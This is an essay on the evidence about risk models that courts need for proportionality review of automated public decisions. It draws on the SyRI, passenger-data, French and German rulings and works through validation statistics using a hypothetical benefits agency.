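# What model transparency a court needs to review an automated decision for proportionality

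## Proportionality review and the evidence a model can supply

Courts use proportionality review to decide whether the state had good enough reason to limit a right. Most rights can be limited if the grounds are strong enough, as when the police search a home or a tax office demands bank records. The court asks in four steps whether the measure has a legitimate aim, whether it contributes to that aim (suitability), whether some less intrusive measure would have achieved the aim about as well (necessity), and whether the benefit justifies the burden on the people affected (balancing).

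Public authorities sometimes use a risk model to choose whom to act against. A risk model is a rule, hand-written or learned from data, that turns facts about a person into a score. The court still asks the same four questions, but to answer them it now needs to know how often the model is right, what else the authority could have used, and whom the model wrongly flags.

A hypothetical benefits agency pays 100,000 households and has substantially overpaid 3,000 of them, but it does not know which. It has the staff to check 5,000 households a year. During a check, a caseworker reads the family's bank statements, may visit the home and can suspend payment. If the agency chose the 5,000 at random, it would expect to find about 150 of the overpaid households. Precision, the share of selected households that were overpaid, would be 3%. Recall, the share of overpaid households that were selected,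 would be 5%. A perfect model would find all 3,000, but an agency that used its full capacity would still check 2,000 households that had not been substantially overpaid, so precision could not exceed 60%. Any useful model performs somewhere between random selection and a perfect model, and much of a proportionality case consists of establishing where.

### The four steps and their legal anchors

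When the agency searches a household's records, the right most obviously affected is the right to respect for private and family life, home and correspondence under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8(2) allows a public authority to interfere with that right only if the interference is "in accordance with the law" and "necessary in a democratic society" for one of several listed purposes, which include preventing crime and protecting the country's economic wellbeing. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 8 of the Convention* (2024) explains that a "necessary" interference must meet a pressing social need and be proportionate to its aim. It is not enough for the interference to be useful or desirable. The Court usually discusses the aim only briefly. For instance, it accepted economic wellbeing as the aim when Hungary's tax authority published the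 names and home addresses of people who had not met their tax obligations. It should accept the recovery of overpaid benefits just as readily.

Proportionality review in EU law rests mainly on Article 52(1) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights. Under the text in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 52*, a limitation on a Charter right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, be necessary, and "genuinely meet objectives of general interest". Where a Charter right corresponds to a Convention right, the two have the same meaning and scope, though EU law may give more protection. Menéndez González and Syrrakos (2024), in *Preserving Public Values in The Automated State*, describe a three-part European test in which a measure must be suitable, necessary, and not excessively burdensome to the individual. This is the same sequence, with the legitimate aim included in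 suitability.

Canadian judges use different names for the steps. Section 1 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms allows limits on rights that the government can "demonstrably" justify, and the Supreme Court of Canada set out the test in *R. v. Oakes* (1986). The objective must be pressing and substantial. There must then be a rational connection between the measure and the objective (suitability), minimal impairment of the right (necessity) and a final balancing. The statute in *Oakes* presumed that anyone who possessed narcotics meant to traffic in them. That is an inference from one fact about a person to another, like those a risk model makes. The Court struck down the presumption because it found no rational connection, though Mathen notes in the *Ottawa Law Review* that this step has rarely decided a case since. Canadian courts have also relaxed the step for presumptions. According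 to the Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1*, the government now need only show that using a presumption is a logical way to pursue the objective, and judges examine at a later step whether the inference itself is sound. A Canadian court might treat a risk score the same way and leave the hard questions about its accuracy to the necessity and balancing steps.

The modern British version comes from *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), in which the UK Supreme Court reviewed a Treasury order that barred the whole financial sector from dealing with one Iranian bank. Lord Reed framed the test as four questions, and the majority endorsed his formulation although he dissented on the result. When balancing, he counted the importance of the aim only to the extent that the measure will contribute to achieving it. This is demanding for a model's owner because, even if benefit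 fraud is a grave problem, only the part of it that the model helps to solve counts.

The Treasury lost by five votes to four because it could not justify singling out Bank Mellat. The risk of financing Iran's weapons programmes was inherent in banking, and comparable banks posed it too. The case did not involve a model, but its reasoning applies well to risk models, which are built to single people out. If a model's scores do not separate overpaid households from the rest, each selection has the same defect as the Treasury's order.

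De Hert (2024), in *Proportionality in Modern Regulatory States Confused about Priorities*, argues that academics present proportionality as a mature, orderly test, while European judges often apply it loosely and skip or merge steps. Even when a party has good evidence on necessity, the court may therefore decide the case on balancing, or without reaching either step. American courts ask similar questions under different doctrines. Under due process, they ask whether a procedure was fair enough given what the person stood to lose and the risk of error. De Hert also contrasts the American levels of scrutiny with the European approach. Under the most demanding level, strict scrutiny, courts ask whether the state narrowly tailored its measure to a compelling interest.

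### "In accordance with the law"

Before a court applies any of the four steps, it checks whether the interference has an adequate legal basis. The law must be accessible to the people it affects and clear enough for them to foresee when the authorities may act. It must also define the scope of officials' discretion and contain safeguards against arbitrary use. If the measure fails this test, the European Court of Human Rights finds a violation and need not examine aim or necessity, although in some surveillance cases it has discussed legality and necessity together. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the Court strongly doubted that Russian provisions on processing biometric data met this standard as a basis for facial recognition, since they seemed to allow it in any kind of judicial proceedings. It held that facial recognition requires detailed rules and strong safeguards, especially when it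 is used live.

Canada's equivalent phrase is "prescribed by law". According to the Department of Justice Canada, a government policy can qualify if it is binding, precise and open to the public, but internal guidelines for officials do not. An agency that set out its scoring rules only in a staff manual would have trouble meeting this requirement.

To assess legality, a court needs documents more than measurements, as a recent English case illustrates. In *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), two claimants challenged the London police's policy on live facial recognition, which scans faces in the street and compares them with a watchlist. They argued only that the policy left officers too much discretion. The High Court dismissed the claim because the policy confined deployments to three kinds of use, set criteria for watchlists and locations, and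 required senior authorisation and a proportionality assessment for each deployment. By contrast, the policy in the earlier *Bridges* case lacked clear criteria for whom the police could look for and where.

The claimants also offered expert reports on the technology's geographical reach and effectiveness, but the court refused them because they did not help to decide whether the policy was lawful. If the claimants had pleaded proportionality, effectiveness would have been directly in issue, since both suitability and balancing depend on it. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, remarks that the narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. According to LBC, a British broadcaster, both claimants intended to continue their challenge, but for now the ruling contains very little on whether the system works well enough to justify its use.

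### Burden of proof and deference

The state normally has to justify a limit on a right. At the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, the government must demonstrate the legitimate aim and the pressing social need. In Canada, the party defending the limit, usually the government, must prove its case on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely right than not. The Department of Justice Canada says the courts will require scientific or social science evidence where it is available. Where the evidence is inconclusive, or nobody could have produced any, reason and logic may be enough. That exception should seldom help the owner of a risk model, because an agency that checks households can count what it finds. European practice is less definite, and De Hert lists the burden of proof among the technicalities that remain vague. A court may treat a gap in the state's evidence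 as a failure to meet the burden of proof, or it may overlook the gap.

How closely judges review a decision depends on deference, the weight they give to the authority's own view. The UK Supreme Court restated the rules in *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), a challenge to sanctions imposed after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The court decides for itself whether a measure is proportionate, so it is not enough that the minister acted rationally. But it gives the minister's view more or less weight depending on the importance of the right, the degree of interference, and how well placed judges are to assess the matter. The majority allowed ministers wide latitude on foreign policy, and accepted that a measure is rationally connected to its aim if it makes some plausible contribution to it.

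Lord Leggatt dissented on Mr Shvidler's appeal. He found no rational connection between freezing Mr Shvidler's assets and restraining Russia, and he thought judges abdicate their responsibility if they defer to the executive on whether it has struck a fair balance. Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court’s judgment in Shvidler* (2025) calls that criticism partly unfair, because the majority made its own assessment and merely gave weight to the government's view.

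The "plausible contribution" standard is a poor fit for risk models, though government lawyers may want to borrow it. The majority relaxed the standard because the public interest was so great and because nobody can readily tell what influences President Putin. A benefits agency, by contrast, can compare the households its model selected with a random sample and report the difference within the year. Canadian courts also call rational connection "not particularly onerous", and they defer more where social policy is complex and the research conflicts. So a weak model may well survive the suitability step in either country. The court then has to consider the model's weakness at the balancing step, where a small gain justifies only a small burden.

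Deference also presupposes that the authority has a considered view. An authority that buys a score without testing it has little expertise for a judge to defer to. The UK Home Office once relied on an American test provider's voice recognition to identify people who had cheated in English tests. Menéndez González and Syrrakos report that the Home Office never directly examined whether the technology was suitable, and they link that failure to the wrongful deportation of thousands of people.

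Under *Shvidler*, the court considers evidence up to the date of the hearing where ministers keep a measure under constant review. This matters for models because they change after launch. An agency could presumably rely on test results from after the decision, and a claimant could rely on later failures.

### The decision as a chain

A model-driven decision has five parts: data, score, cut-off, human step and consequence. The benefits agency collects facts about each household, and the model turns them into a score. The agency selects households that score above the cut-off for a check. It sets the cut-off so that 5,000 households score above it, because that is how many its staff can check. A caseworker then reviews each file, though the care taken may vary. The consequence is whatever happens to the family as a result.

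Mr Thompson's encounter with the London police was similar. 5 Essex Chambers' *Facial Recognition Technology Challenge Fails* (2026) explains that the software expresses a face as numerical values and compares them with those of people on the watchlist to find likely matches. In February 2024 it matched Mr Thompson, near London Bridge, to a picture of his brother. Officers stopped and questioned him, asked him to prove his identity, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. A court could place the fault in the similarity score, in the threshold for a match, or in how the officers acted on the match. Each calls for different evidence. For example, a report on the software's accuracy would not show whether officers treat a match as a lead or as proof.

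It also matters whether the claimant is challenging a whole scheme or one decision. In a challenge to a scheme, the claimant argues that the authority should not be selecting people in this way at all. The litigation over SyRI, a Dutch government system for flagging possible welfare fraud, was of this kind, and so was *Thompson and Carlo*, although it arose partly from one man's bad experience. In a challenge to one decision, the scheme stands and the court asks whether the authority was justified in what it did to a particular household. A scheme may be proportionate overall and still treat one family very unfairly, and a family may win because a caseworker ignored its documents, even though the authority keeps using the same model.

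Courts review general rules and individual decisions differently. The European Court of Human Rights accepts that a state may adopt general rules for pre-defined situations, even if they produce some hard cases, and it then looks mainly at the quality of the legislative choices behind the rule. It does not accept this where someone may lose their only home, which normally requires an individual examination. Canadian courts apply the *Oakes* test to laws. For individual discretionary decisions, they follow a line of cases that began with *Doré* in 2012 and ask whether the official reasonably balanced the right against the purposes of the statute. If a model's score largely determined the outcome, it is hard to see how the official could have done this without knowing what the score was based on.

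### The kinds of evidence

The simplest evidence is a description of the system: which data go in, what the score predicts, what the cut-off is and what staff do when a case is flagged. The authority can also hand over source code. In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) think that a high-stakes lawsuit warrants disclosing code and training and testing data, but warn that in other cases code may add little to an understanding of the system as a whole. They distinguish transparency, which can mean making information available as it is, from explainability, which means making it intelligible. Giving a judge a printout of a million parameters would provide transparency but not explainability.

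Validation results measure how a model performed on cases whose true answer someone has established. They matter most when the model's workings are hard to follow. Williams's *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* contrasts systems of hand-written rules, which are complex but transparent, with neural networks, whose layers of interconnected nodes are far harder to follow, and points out that one can still assess how well an opaque model performs. In Williams's toy example, a system that has to pick out 14 suns from among 23 shapes selects seven shapes, four of them suns. Its precision, the share of selected shapes that are suns, is 4/7. Its recall, the share of suns it selected, is 4/14, and its share of correct answers is 10/23. The measure a court should care about depends on whether wrongly selecting a case or missing one does more harm.

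A comparison applies an alternative method to the same cases. An audit examines the system thoroughly, ideally by someone independent of it, and generally requires logs, which record what the system did and when. All of this contributes to a system-level explanation of how the model treats everyone, as distinct from an individual explanation of why one person received a particular result. The newest kind of evidence comes from researchers who examine the numbers inside a neural network to try to work out what it has computed.

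| Legal step | Factual question about the model | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| In accordance with the law | Which rules govern its use, and could the public read them? | Statute, published policy, description of the system |
| Aim | What did the authority want to achieve when it adopted the model? | Policy papers, definition of what the score predicts |
| Suitability | Does selection by score find more of the people sought than selection without it? | Validation results, outcomes of past checks |
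| Necessity | Would a simpler model, less data or another procedure do about as well? | Comparisons on the same cases |
| Balancing | How much does the model add, and whom does it wrongly burden, how heavily? | Validation results, audits of errors by group, individual explanations |

The table has no separate row for code and model internals because they can be relevant to almost any of these questions, often as a way to check whether the other evidence is true.

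Much of this evidence has to exist before anyone sues. The Department of Justice Canada advises officials to start gathering it while they are developing a policy, to keep monitoring the policy's effects afterwards, and to keep the evidence in a form they can publish. The advice concerns legislation, but it suits the benefits agency at least as well. If the agency tried only one model and kept no random sample of households for comparison, it will have little evidence to show a judge who asks what the model added or why a less intrusive measure would not have been enough.

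## Describing the system and fixing the version under review

A court needs to know what data a model uses and how it works before it can decide whether the model's benefits justify its burdens. Suppose one benefits agency scores households on four facts from its own files, using weights that an official chose. Another agency feeds tax, debt, housing and insurance records on every household into a neural network. Even if both find overpaid households at the same rate, the second intrudes much further into private life and needs a stronger justification. The description should also identify the version under review, so that the court can tell whether the other evidence applies to it. If an agency tested its model with one cut-off and then used another, a judge can learn little from the test about the families the agency checked.

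In its ruling on SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection system, The Hague District Court (2020, para. 6.44) held that the seriousness of the interference depended partly on "what precisely SyRI is". The Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned similarly about airline passenger data in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022, para. 103), saying that the extent of an interference by automated analysis essentially depends on the models, criteria and databases used.

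### The SyRI judgment

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, allowed Dutch authorities to link their records to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. Two or more bodies, such as a city and the tax administration, could apply to the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment to run a project. A processing agency replaced names and addresses with codes and ran the combined file against a risk model. It then restored the identities of the people the model had flagged, and analysts at a government inspectorate decided which of them deserved investigation. The minister issued a "risk report" on each of those people, which could stay in a register for two years. People could ask whether they were in the register, but nobody had to notify them if they were.

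The rules listed 17 categories of data, including tax, debts, housing, education and pensions. The court found it hard to imagine any personal data that would not qualify (6.98). Several civil society groups sued to have the legislation set aside. Two individuals joined them, but the court declared their claims inadmissible because they had shown no concrete sign that SyRI had processed their data (6.15). Few people could have shown this, because the system did not notify anyone.

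The claimants called SyRI a dragnet that used deep learning (neural networks with many layers) and data mining (searching large datasets for patterns that nobody specified in advance). The Advisory Division of the Council of State had also linked SyRI to deep learning and self-learning systems. The State replied that SyRI only compared existing, factual records to find discrepancies, using "a simple decision tree". A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a result.

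In paragraph 6.49, the court held that it could not assess whether the State's description was correct. The State had withheld both the risk model and its indicators, the facts about a person that counted as signs of fraud, and had given the court no other objectively verifiable information. The court called this a deliberate choice, which the State justified by saying that people would adjust their behaviour if they knew the indicators.

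The court nevertheless accepted, based on what ministers had told parliament, that SyRI was not using deep learning or data mining at the time. But the legal definition of a risk model did not exclude those techniques, and the law expressly let officials adjust the model and develop new ones (6.51). The court therefore reviewed what the law permitted as well as what the State said it was doing. If an authority runs a simple model under a broad power and wants judges to assess only that model, it needs a rule that confines it to that model.

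During the proceedings, the State explained a little more about the model. It consisted of indicators, links between them and a cut-off (6.89). Each indicator earned points, and rarer indicators earned more. A case that scored below the cut-off did not become a potential hit. The legislature had given a few examples of indicators, such as a bank balance that grew exponentially within a year, or several lock-up garages combined with several newly registered vehicles. To illustrate with invented numbers, the bank balance might earn five points and the garages and vehicles four. With a cut-off of eight, neither would be enough alone, but a person with both would be flagged.

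A model that adds up points is a scorecard, which is not obviously the same as a decision tree. It is also unclear why rarity should earn points. Even if only one household in a thousand rents three garages, that helps to find fraud only if such households commit fraud more often than others. Validation could have shown whether they do. The State said that the inspectorate had validated the model and verified the indicators in practice, but the court had no insight into either exercise. It concluded that nobody could check how the decision tree came about or what its steps were, and that a person could hardly defend themselves against a risk report (6.89 and 6.90).

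The State pointed to its analysts, who checked the flagged cases for errors before anyone received a risk report, but the court found this insufficient because how they made the final selection was also secret (6.94). The State had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that the model would make biased links based on low income or an immigrant background. Without the indicators, the court could not tell whether the safeguards dealt with that risk.

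The central holding, in paragraph 6.95, is that without insight into the indicators and the model, "or at least without further legal safeguards to compensate", the court could not conclude that the interference would always be proportionate. The "or" means that a state may be able to keep a model secret if the law provides a safeguard that compensates for the secrecy.

The court did not specify which safeguards would be enough, but its criticisms suggest what was missing. Each participating body assessed only whether its own data were needed. No independent third party reviewed the whole project in advance, including all the linked files (6.99). A steering group advised the minister, but its advice was not binding and its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud (6.101). The State had also not carried out a data protection impact assessment for each project, although as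 far as the court knew there had been only five projects since the legislation took effect (6.105). An independent reviewer who could see the model and stop a project would presumably have been an important safeguard in the court's view.

The court ruled that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect because they breached Article 8(2) of the European Convention. It based the ruling on the requirement that an interference be necessary in a democratic society, and left open whether the law was clear and accessible enough (6.72).

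### What the Hague court did not require

The claimants argued that the SyRI projects had produced no results and were therefore ineffective. In paragraph 6.77, the court held that, under Strasbourg case law, a state can show a pressing social need without first establishing that a measure is actually effective. It relied instead on the State's uncontested figures for the scale of fraud, which were €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. It concluded that SyRI was not an unsuitable instrument. The State lost the case, but it did not have to show how many of the people flagged by SyRI had committed fraud.

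This is lenient, and a later court need not read it too broadly. A court could accept that a state need not prove a new system effective before launch, since that is a lot to ask, and still ask for the results several years later. SyRI was no longer new. The authorities had used it or its precursors in 22 projects between 2008 and 2014, and the 2014 rules required them to report back on the outcome of each risk report.

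The court also refused to order the State to disclose the risk models from two projects. It held that the claimants could use a separate administrative-law procedure, and that losing on the legislation did not oblige the State to hand over the models (6.115). The claimants won without seeing a model. The court did not object to risk profiles as such. It distinguished earlier Dutch cases in which authorities had exchanged a limited set of data and justified their profiles by objective criteria (6.102).

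### Models that change after launch

A description of a system can be accurate when an authority writes it and wrong by the time of the hearing. The SyRI rules required the minister to evaluate the model using feedback from each project, and analysts could then adjust it. In machine learning, software adjusts the model's weights during training until its predictions fit past cases. The authority can then freeze the weights and use the same model until somebody decides to replace it, or let the system keep adjusting them as new cases arrive.

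Janneke Gerards, in *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), compares training a model to taking a snapshot. A model that cannot adapt soon loses its relevance as the world changes. Many systems therefore update themselves, which keeps them current but makes it easy for people to lose their understanding of how they work.

Suppose the benefits agency's model gives a family a score of 61 in March. The cut-off is 60, so a caseworker visits. The agency retrains the model in June. In September, the family's lawyer asks the agency to recalculate the score, and it comes out at 48. Both scores may be correct for their versions, but only the March version explains the visit. If the agency has overwritten that version, nobody can reproduce the decision under review. The same difficulty arises if an agency keeps an old version but does not release it, as CNAF, the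 French family benefits fund, did with an older model.

Under *Shvidler*, a British court can sometimes consider later evidence. Tests of the June model could help to show that the scheme is proportionate now, but they could not show whether the agency had good reason to select this family in March.

### The passenger-data judgment

*Ligue des droits humains* concerned the EU's Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive of 2016, which requires airlines to send booking data to a national police unit. The unit compares the data with databases or with "pre-determined criteria". Gerards cites an example from the European Commission, in which the criteria pick out a passenger on a known drug-trafficking route who bought the ticket at the last moment and paid in cash. Staff must check each match individually before passing it to other authorities. The CJEU upheld the Directive but interpreted it narrowly.

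The judges had figures from human reviews in 2018 and 2019, which found that the automated system had wrongly identified at least five out of six of the people it flagged (paragraph 106). Its precision was therefore at most about 17%. The true precision may be even lower, because a match counted as correct if the reviewers upheld it, whether or not the passenger had done anything wrong. The figure also combines matches against databases with matches against criteria, so it does not show how well the criteria worked on their own.

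In the Court's view, these errors limited the system's suitability but did not eliminate it, because the system had already helped to identify some passengers who posed a risk (123). Its suitability depended essentially on the human check (124). That check was therefore part of the system under review, and an authority that described only the software would have omitted the part that made the scheme lawful.

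In paragraph 194, the Court held that because the criteria must be "pre-determined", the Directive rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process "without human intervention or review", in particular the criteria and their weighting. In paragraph 195, it also objected to the opacity of such systems. It might be impossible to understand why a program had produced a match, in which case staff could not check the match properly. The passenger might also lose the right to an effective remedy under Article 47 of the EU Charter, especially when trying to show discrimination.

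Lawyers disagree about how much this forbids. Rotenberg, writing in the ELI Newsletter (2022), understood the Court to have drawn "a red line" against machine learning because such systems are opaque and usually judge people by statistical inference. Thönnes (2022) argued in *A Directive altered beyond recognition* that, strictly speaking, the judgment contains no general ban on machine learning. On this account, the Court excluded systems that can change their own criteria without human involvement, and systems too opaque for people to challenge the results effectively. Thönnes accepted that this might rule out most of the AI software available in 2022, but worried that security agencies could avoid the restriction by choosing the right system. Gerards finds paragraph 194 ambiguous and takes it to allow machine learning only under very strict conditions.

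The narrower reading fits the judgment better. If the Court had meant to exclude every model that learned from data, it would have had no reason to specify changes made without human intervention or review. In paragraph 201 it also required the authorities to review their criteria regularly, update them as circumstances change, and use experience to reduce false matches, so it clearly did not object to change itself. A model with frozen weights could therefore comply with paragraph 194 if an official approves each version before release.

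A frozen neural network might still fail on opacity, because freezing it does not make it easier to understand. But the Court said only that it "might be impossible" to understand such a system and that its use "may" deprive people of a remedy, so an authority can try to prove that its own model is intelligible enough. The opacity objection also applies more widely than the first objection, because it depends on the right to a remedy, which people can invoke wherever EU law applies. The first objection depends on the word "pre-determined" in one directive, which does not govern a benefits agency.

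The Court also said that the police units must document all processing connected with the advance assessment of passengers, including the human review (207). During the administrative procedure, the person need not learn the exact criteria but must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to sue (210). If the person sues, the court must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs operate. The claimant must be able to do so too, except where state security is threatened (211). An authority will find it hard to comply if it no longer has the version of the criteria and programs it used.

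### The French and German rulings

The French Constitutional Council had dealt with self-learning systems four years earlier, in decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018. A new law allowed public authorities to make some individual decisions solely by algorithm. Its opponents argued that a self-learning algorithm could revise the rules it applied, so officials would no longer know the basis for their decisions. The Council upheld the law only because it limited how such algorithms could be used. The authority must state that it used an algorithm and, on request, explain the algorithm's main characteristics. The person affected must be able to appeal to officials who do not rely on the algorithm alone, and a judge can also require the authority to disclose those characteristics. The law also bars fully automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

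Two of the Council's conclusions go further than the Hague judgment. First, an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm if it cannot explain how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret. Second, whoever is responsible for the system must control its operation and changes well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and in intelligible form, how it was applied to them. An algorithm therefore may not be the sole basis for a decision if it can revise its own rules without the control and validation of whoever is responsible for it. This is close to the CJEU's phrase "without human intervention or review" and lends some support to the narrower reading of paragraph 194. The Conseil constitutionnel (2023) listed the ruling among its case law on algorithms in the file for a later case, 2023-850 DC.

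The French rule has a large gap, however, because it applies only when the algorithm is the sole basis for the decision. The benefits agency's caseworkers review each file, so the agency would probably fall outside the rule even if they almost never disagreed with the score.

In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that police data analysis provisions in Hesse and Hamburg were unconstitutional (Bundesverfassungsgericht, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis*, 2023). The provisions had authorised the police to run automated analyses of stored personal data. According to the headnotes in the court's decision (Bundesverfassungsgericht, *Automated data analysis*, 2023), such analysis interferes with the right to informational self-determination of everyone whose data the police use, even though the police already hold the data. This right protects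 a person's control over their own data.

The German court also explained what makes the interference more or less severe. The main factors are the type and amount of data and the permitted method of analysis, according to *Verfassungsrechtliche Anforderungen bei automatisierter Datenanalyse durch Polizei und Nachrichtendienste beachten!* (2023) by the DSK, the national conference of data protection authorities. *The German Federal Constitutional Court’s 2023 Judgment on Automated Data Analysis* (Brodowski, 2024) places the methods on a scale from a simple search through more complex algorithms to machine learning. Severity also depends on whether the data come from ordinary police work or from a measure as intrusive as hacking a device.

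As in the SyRI case, the judges assessed the most intrusive system the law allowed. Hesse used software from the American company Palantir. bidt's *Artificial intelligence in court* reports that the state used only an ordinary algorithm, but that its law was broad enough to allow AI. The court therefore set its standards on the premise that the police would use AI.

The German ruling comes closest to making version control (keeping every version of a system with a dated record of changes) a legal requirement. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2023) accepted that a legislature may leave organisational and technical details to the administration, but it must then ensure that the administration sets the criteria for each analysis in general form, documents them reliably and publishes them in a way the law prescribes. One purpose is to enable oversight, in particular by data protection officers.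 The published policy in *Thompson and Carlo* served a similar purpose for watchlists, although the High Court did not have to examine the software. The German court did not mention software versions in that passage, but an administration that changes its criteria without recording the change has not documented them reliably.

German legislatures have since then adopted a variety of new federal and state rules, two of which already face constitutional complaints, according to Bäuerle (2026) in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*. GFF, the civil rights organisation behind the 2023 case, has complaints pending against the Bavarian and Hessian rules. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislatures have made so little use of the court's advice on reducing severity, above all by limiting which datasets go into the analysis. EU legislation now applies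 as well. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, considers that these police tools will usually count as high-risk systems under the AI Act, but that many of the constitutional limits remain unsettled.

### A minimum description

No court has yet published a checklist for describing a model, so the following list draws on what the four rulings required or found missing. Any authority that knows what it is running should be able to provide the items listed.

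| Item | What the authority should record | Why the court needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Every data field the model uses, where it comes from and why the authority first collected it | To judge how far the model intrudes into private life |
| Source of weights | Whether officials chose the weights or software learned them, and from which past cases | To see whether past results support the scoring |
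| Cut-off | Its value, who set it and why | To know how many people the authority selects, and on what grounds |
| Human step | What reviewers see, which criteria they apply and how often they reject a match | To decide whether the review corrects errors |
| Version dates | When each version entered and left service, and which one scored the claimant | To tie the evidence to the decision under review |
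| Change log | What changed, who approved it and how the results differed | To check that people controlled the changes |

The change log is probably the hardest item to keep well. An official who signs off a retrained neural network learns almost nothing from a list of its new weights. Running the old and new versions on the same households is more useful because it shows whose results change. The benefits agency always selects 5,000 households, so its totals would look the same after retraining even if 1,200 of the households were different. The official ought to know which kinds of family have moved above the cut-off before approving the new version.

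Authorities will object, as the Dutch State did, that people could use such a description to avoid detection. The objection has some merit for the exact indicators and the cut-off, because a person who knows that a third garage triggers a check can rent it in someone else's name. It has very little merit for the rest of the list, because knowing when the agency last retrained its model or how often caseworkers reject a match doesn't help anyone hide an overpayment. Even for the sensitive items, the objection applies only to public disclosure and does not excuse the agency from having the record.

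## Testing whether the model serves its aim

An agency could give a court every item in that description and still not know whether its model finds overpaid households. An account of the model's logic shows how it ranks households, but not whether those ranked highest were actually overpaid. For example, a scorecard that gave five points for a birthday in March would be transparent but useless for finding overpayments. SyRI's indicators sound more sensible, but the scorecard alone can't show whether they predict fraud.

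To show suitability, the authority has to check the people the model selected, count how many were selected correctly, and compare the result with what the authority would have found without the model. An explanation of the model cannot show that it works, although it can sometimes discredit the model by exposing a faulty rule.

### What the model adds to random checks

The benefits agency's 5,000 random checks find 150 overpaid households. Suppose the 5,000 households with the highest scores contain 900.

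| | Random selection | Model's top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid households found | 150 | 900 |
| Households checked for nothing | 4,850 | 4,100 |
| Precision | 3% | 18% |
| Recall | 5% | 30% |
| False-flag rate | 5% | 4.2% |

The false-flag rate is the share of the 97,000 correctly paid households that the agency checked all the same.

The model finds six times as many overpaid households as random selection, and any court should accept that as a contribution to the aim. Correctly paid families gain much less, since the number of them checked falls by only 750, or about 15%. This is because the agency used the whole improvement to find more overpayments. It could instead have found the same 150 overpaid households as before by checking fewer than 1,000. In court, the agency's lawyer will accurately say that the model is six times better than chance, while the family's lawyer will say,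 also accurately, that it is wrong about 82% of the people it selects.

Precision also depends heavily on how common the target is. If *p* is the share of households that the agency overpaid, then

precision = (recall × *p*) / (recall × *p* + false-flag rate × (1 − *p*)).

With a recall of 30%, a false-flag rate of 4.2% and *p* at 3%, this gives a precision of 18%. If the agency had overpaid only 300 households instead of 3,000, and recall and the false-flag rate stayed the same, the model would find 90 of them and wrongly flag about 4,200 others, so precision would drop to 2%. Even an excellent model that caught 90% of these 300 households and wrongly flagged only 5% of the rest would have a precision of only 5%.

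Low precision is therefore weak evidence that a model ranks people badly. The EU's passenger-data system had a precision of at most 17%, which could be impressive or poor depending on how rare its targets were. To judge suitability, a court needs to know how many times higher the model's precision is than that of random selection. It needs the precision itself later, for balancing, because that shows how many people are checked needlessly for each success. In the original example, between four and five correctly paid families are checked for each overpaid family found. With the same model and the rarer target, the number is 47.

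### How validation can mislead

The agency normally knows the truth only about households it has checked. If caseworkers have always focused on large families, the files contain many outcomes for large families and almost none for pensioners who live alone. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) calls this the selective labels problem and argues that the standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often cannot fix it.

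The distortion can be very large. *Hidden Tails* (2026) gives an example with two groups. The larger group, 82% of the population, never has the bad outcome, and observers see the results for 95% of its members. The other 18% always have the bad outcome, but observers see the results for only 4% of them. The rate of bad outcomes is therefore about 0.9% among the observed cases, compared with 18% in the whole population.

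Selective labels also prevent the agency from calculating recall. It can calculate precision from the 5,000 households it checked, but it doesn't know how many overpayments it missed among the other 95,000. In the running example, the figure of 3,000 overpaid households would most obviously come from applying the 3% overpayment rate in the random checks to all 100,000 households.

Test results also go out of date, because benefit rules change, people move, and those who cheat learn what attracts attention. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) sets out when random audits can support a claim about a fraud system's errors as conditions change. The guarantee assumes a limit, fixed in advance, on how much the average error risk changes during the period, and the method cannot verify that assumption. An agency that relies on old tests makes a similar assumption, usually without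 stating it, so a judge should ask when the tests took place and what has changed since.

Another common fault is measuring something other than the stated aim. Suppose only 90 of the 900 overpaid households had lied, and the rest were overpaid because of honest mistakes by them or the agency. The model's precision is still 18% if the agency's aim is to recover money, but only 1.8% if it told parliament that the model was for catching fraud. A court should compare the outcome the agency measured with the purpose it pleads.

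Whether a model serves its aim also depends on how caseworkers use its scores. Accurate scores help little if staff ignore them, and inaccurate ones do more harm if staff follow them blindly. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of five years of decisions at a public employment agency, reports that evidence is limited on how such systems behave inside the organisations that use them. Caseworkers can also distort the test. If they know that the model flagged a household, they may search its bank statements for longer and find more, which makes the model look better than it is.

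An authority can measure the human step by experiment. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a trial that randomised whether child-protection teams could see an algorithm's score. The main sample of 4,681 children excluded 251 others whom the algorithm had scored during a pilot, because the teams might have remembered those scores. Access to the tool increased the share of cases with a score recorded in the team's meeting notes by about 73 percentage points. The effect is large, but some staff who had the score may still not have used it, or at least not written it down.

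### A random comparison group

The best remedy for selective labels is to keep checking some people at random. The benefits agency might reserve 500 of its 5,000 annual checks for randomly chosen households, without telling caseworkers which they are. It should find about 15 overpayments among them, though chance could easily make the number anything from 8 to 22. If the model's precision is 18%, the agency could say that the model does between four and twelve times as well as random selection. That is enough to show that the model helps, but not to claim that it does exactly six times as well.

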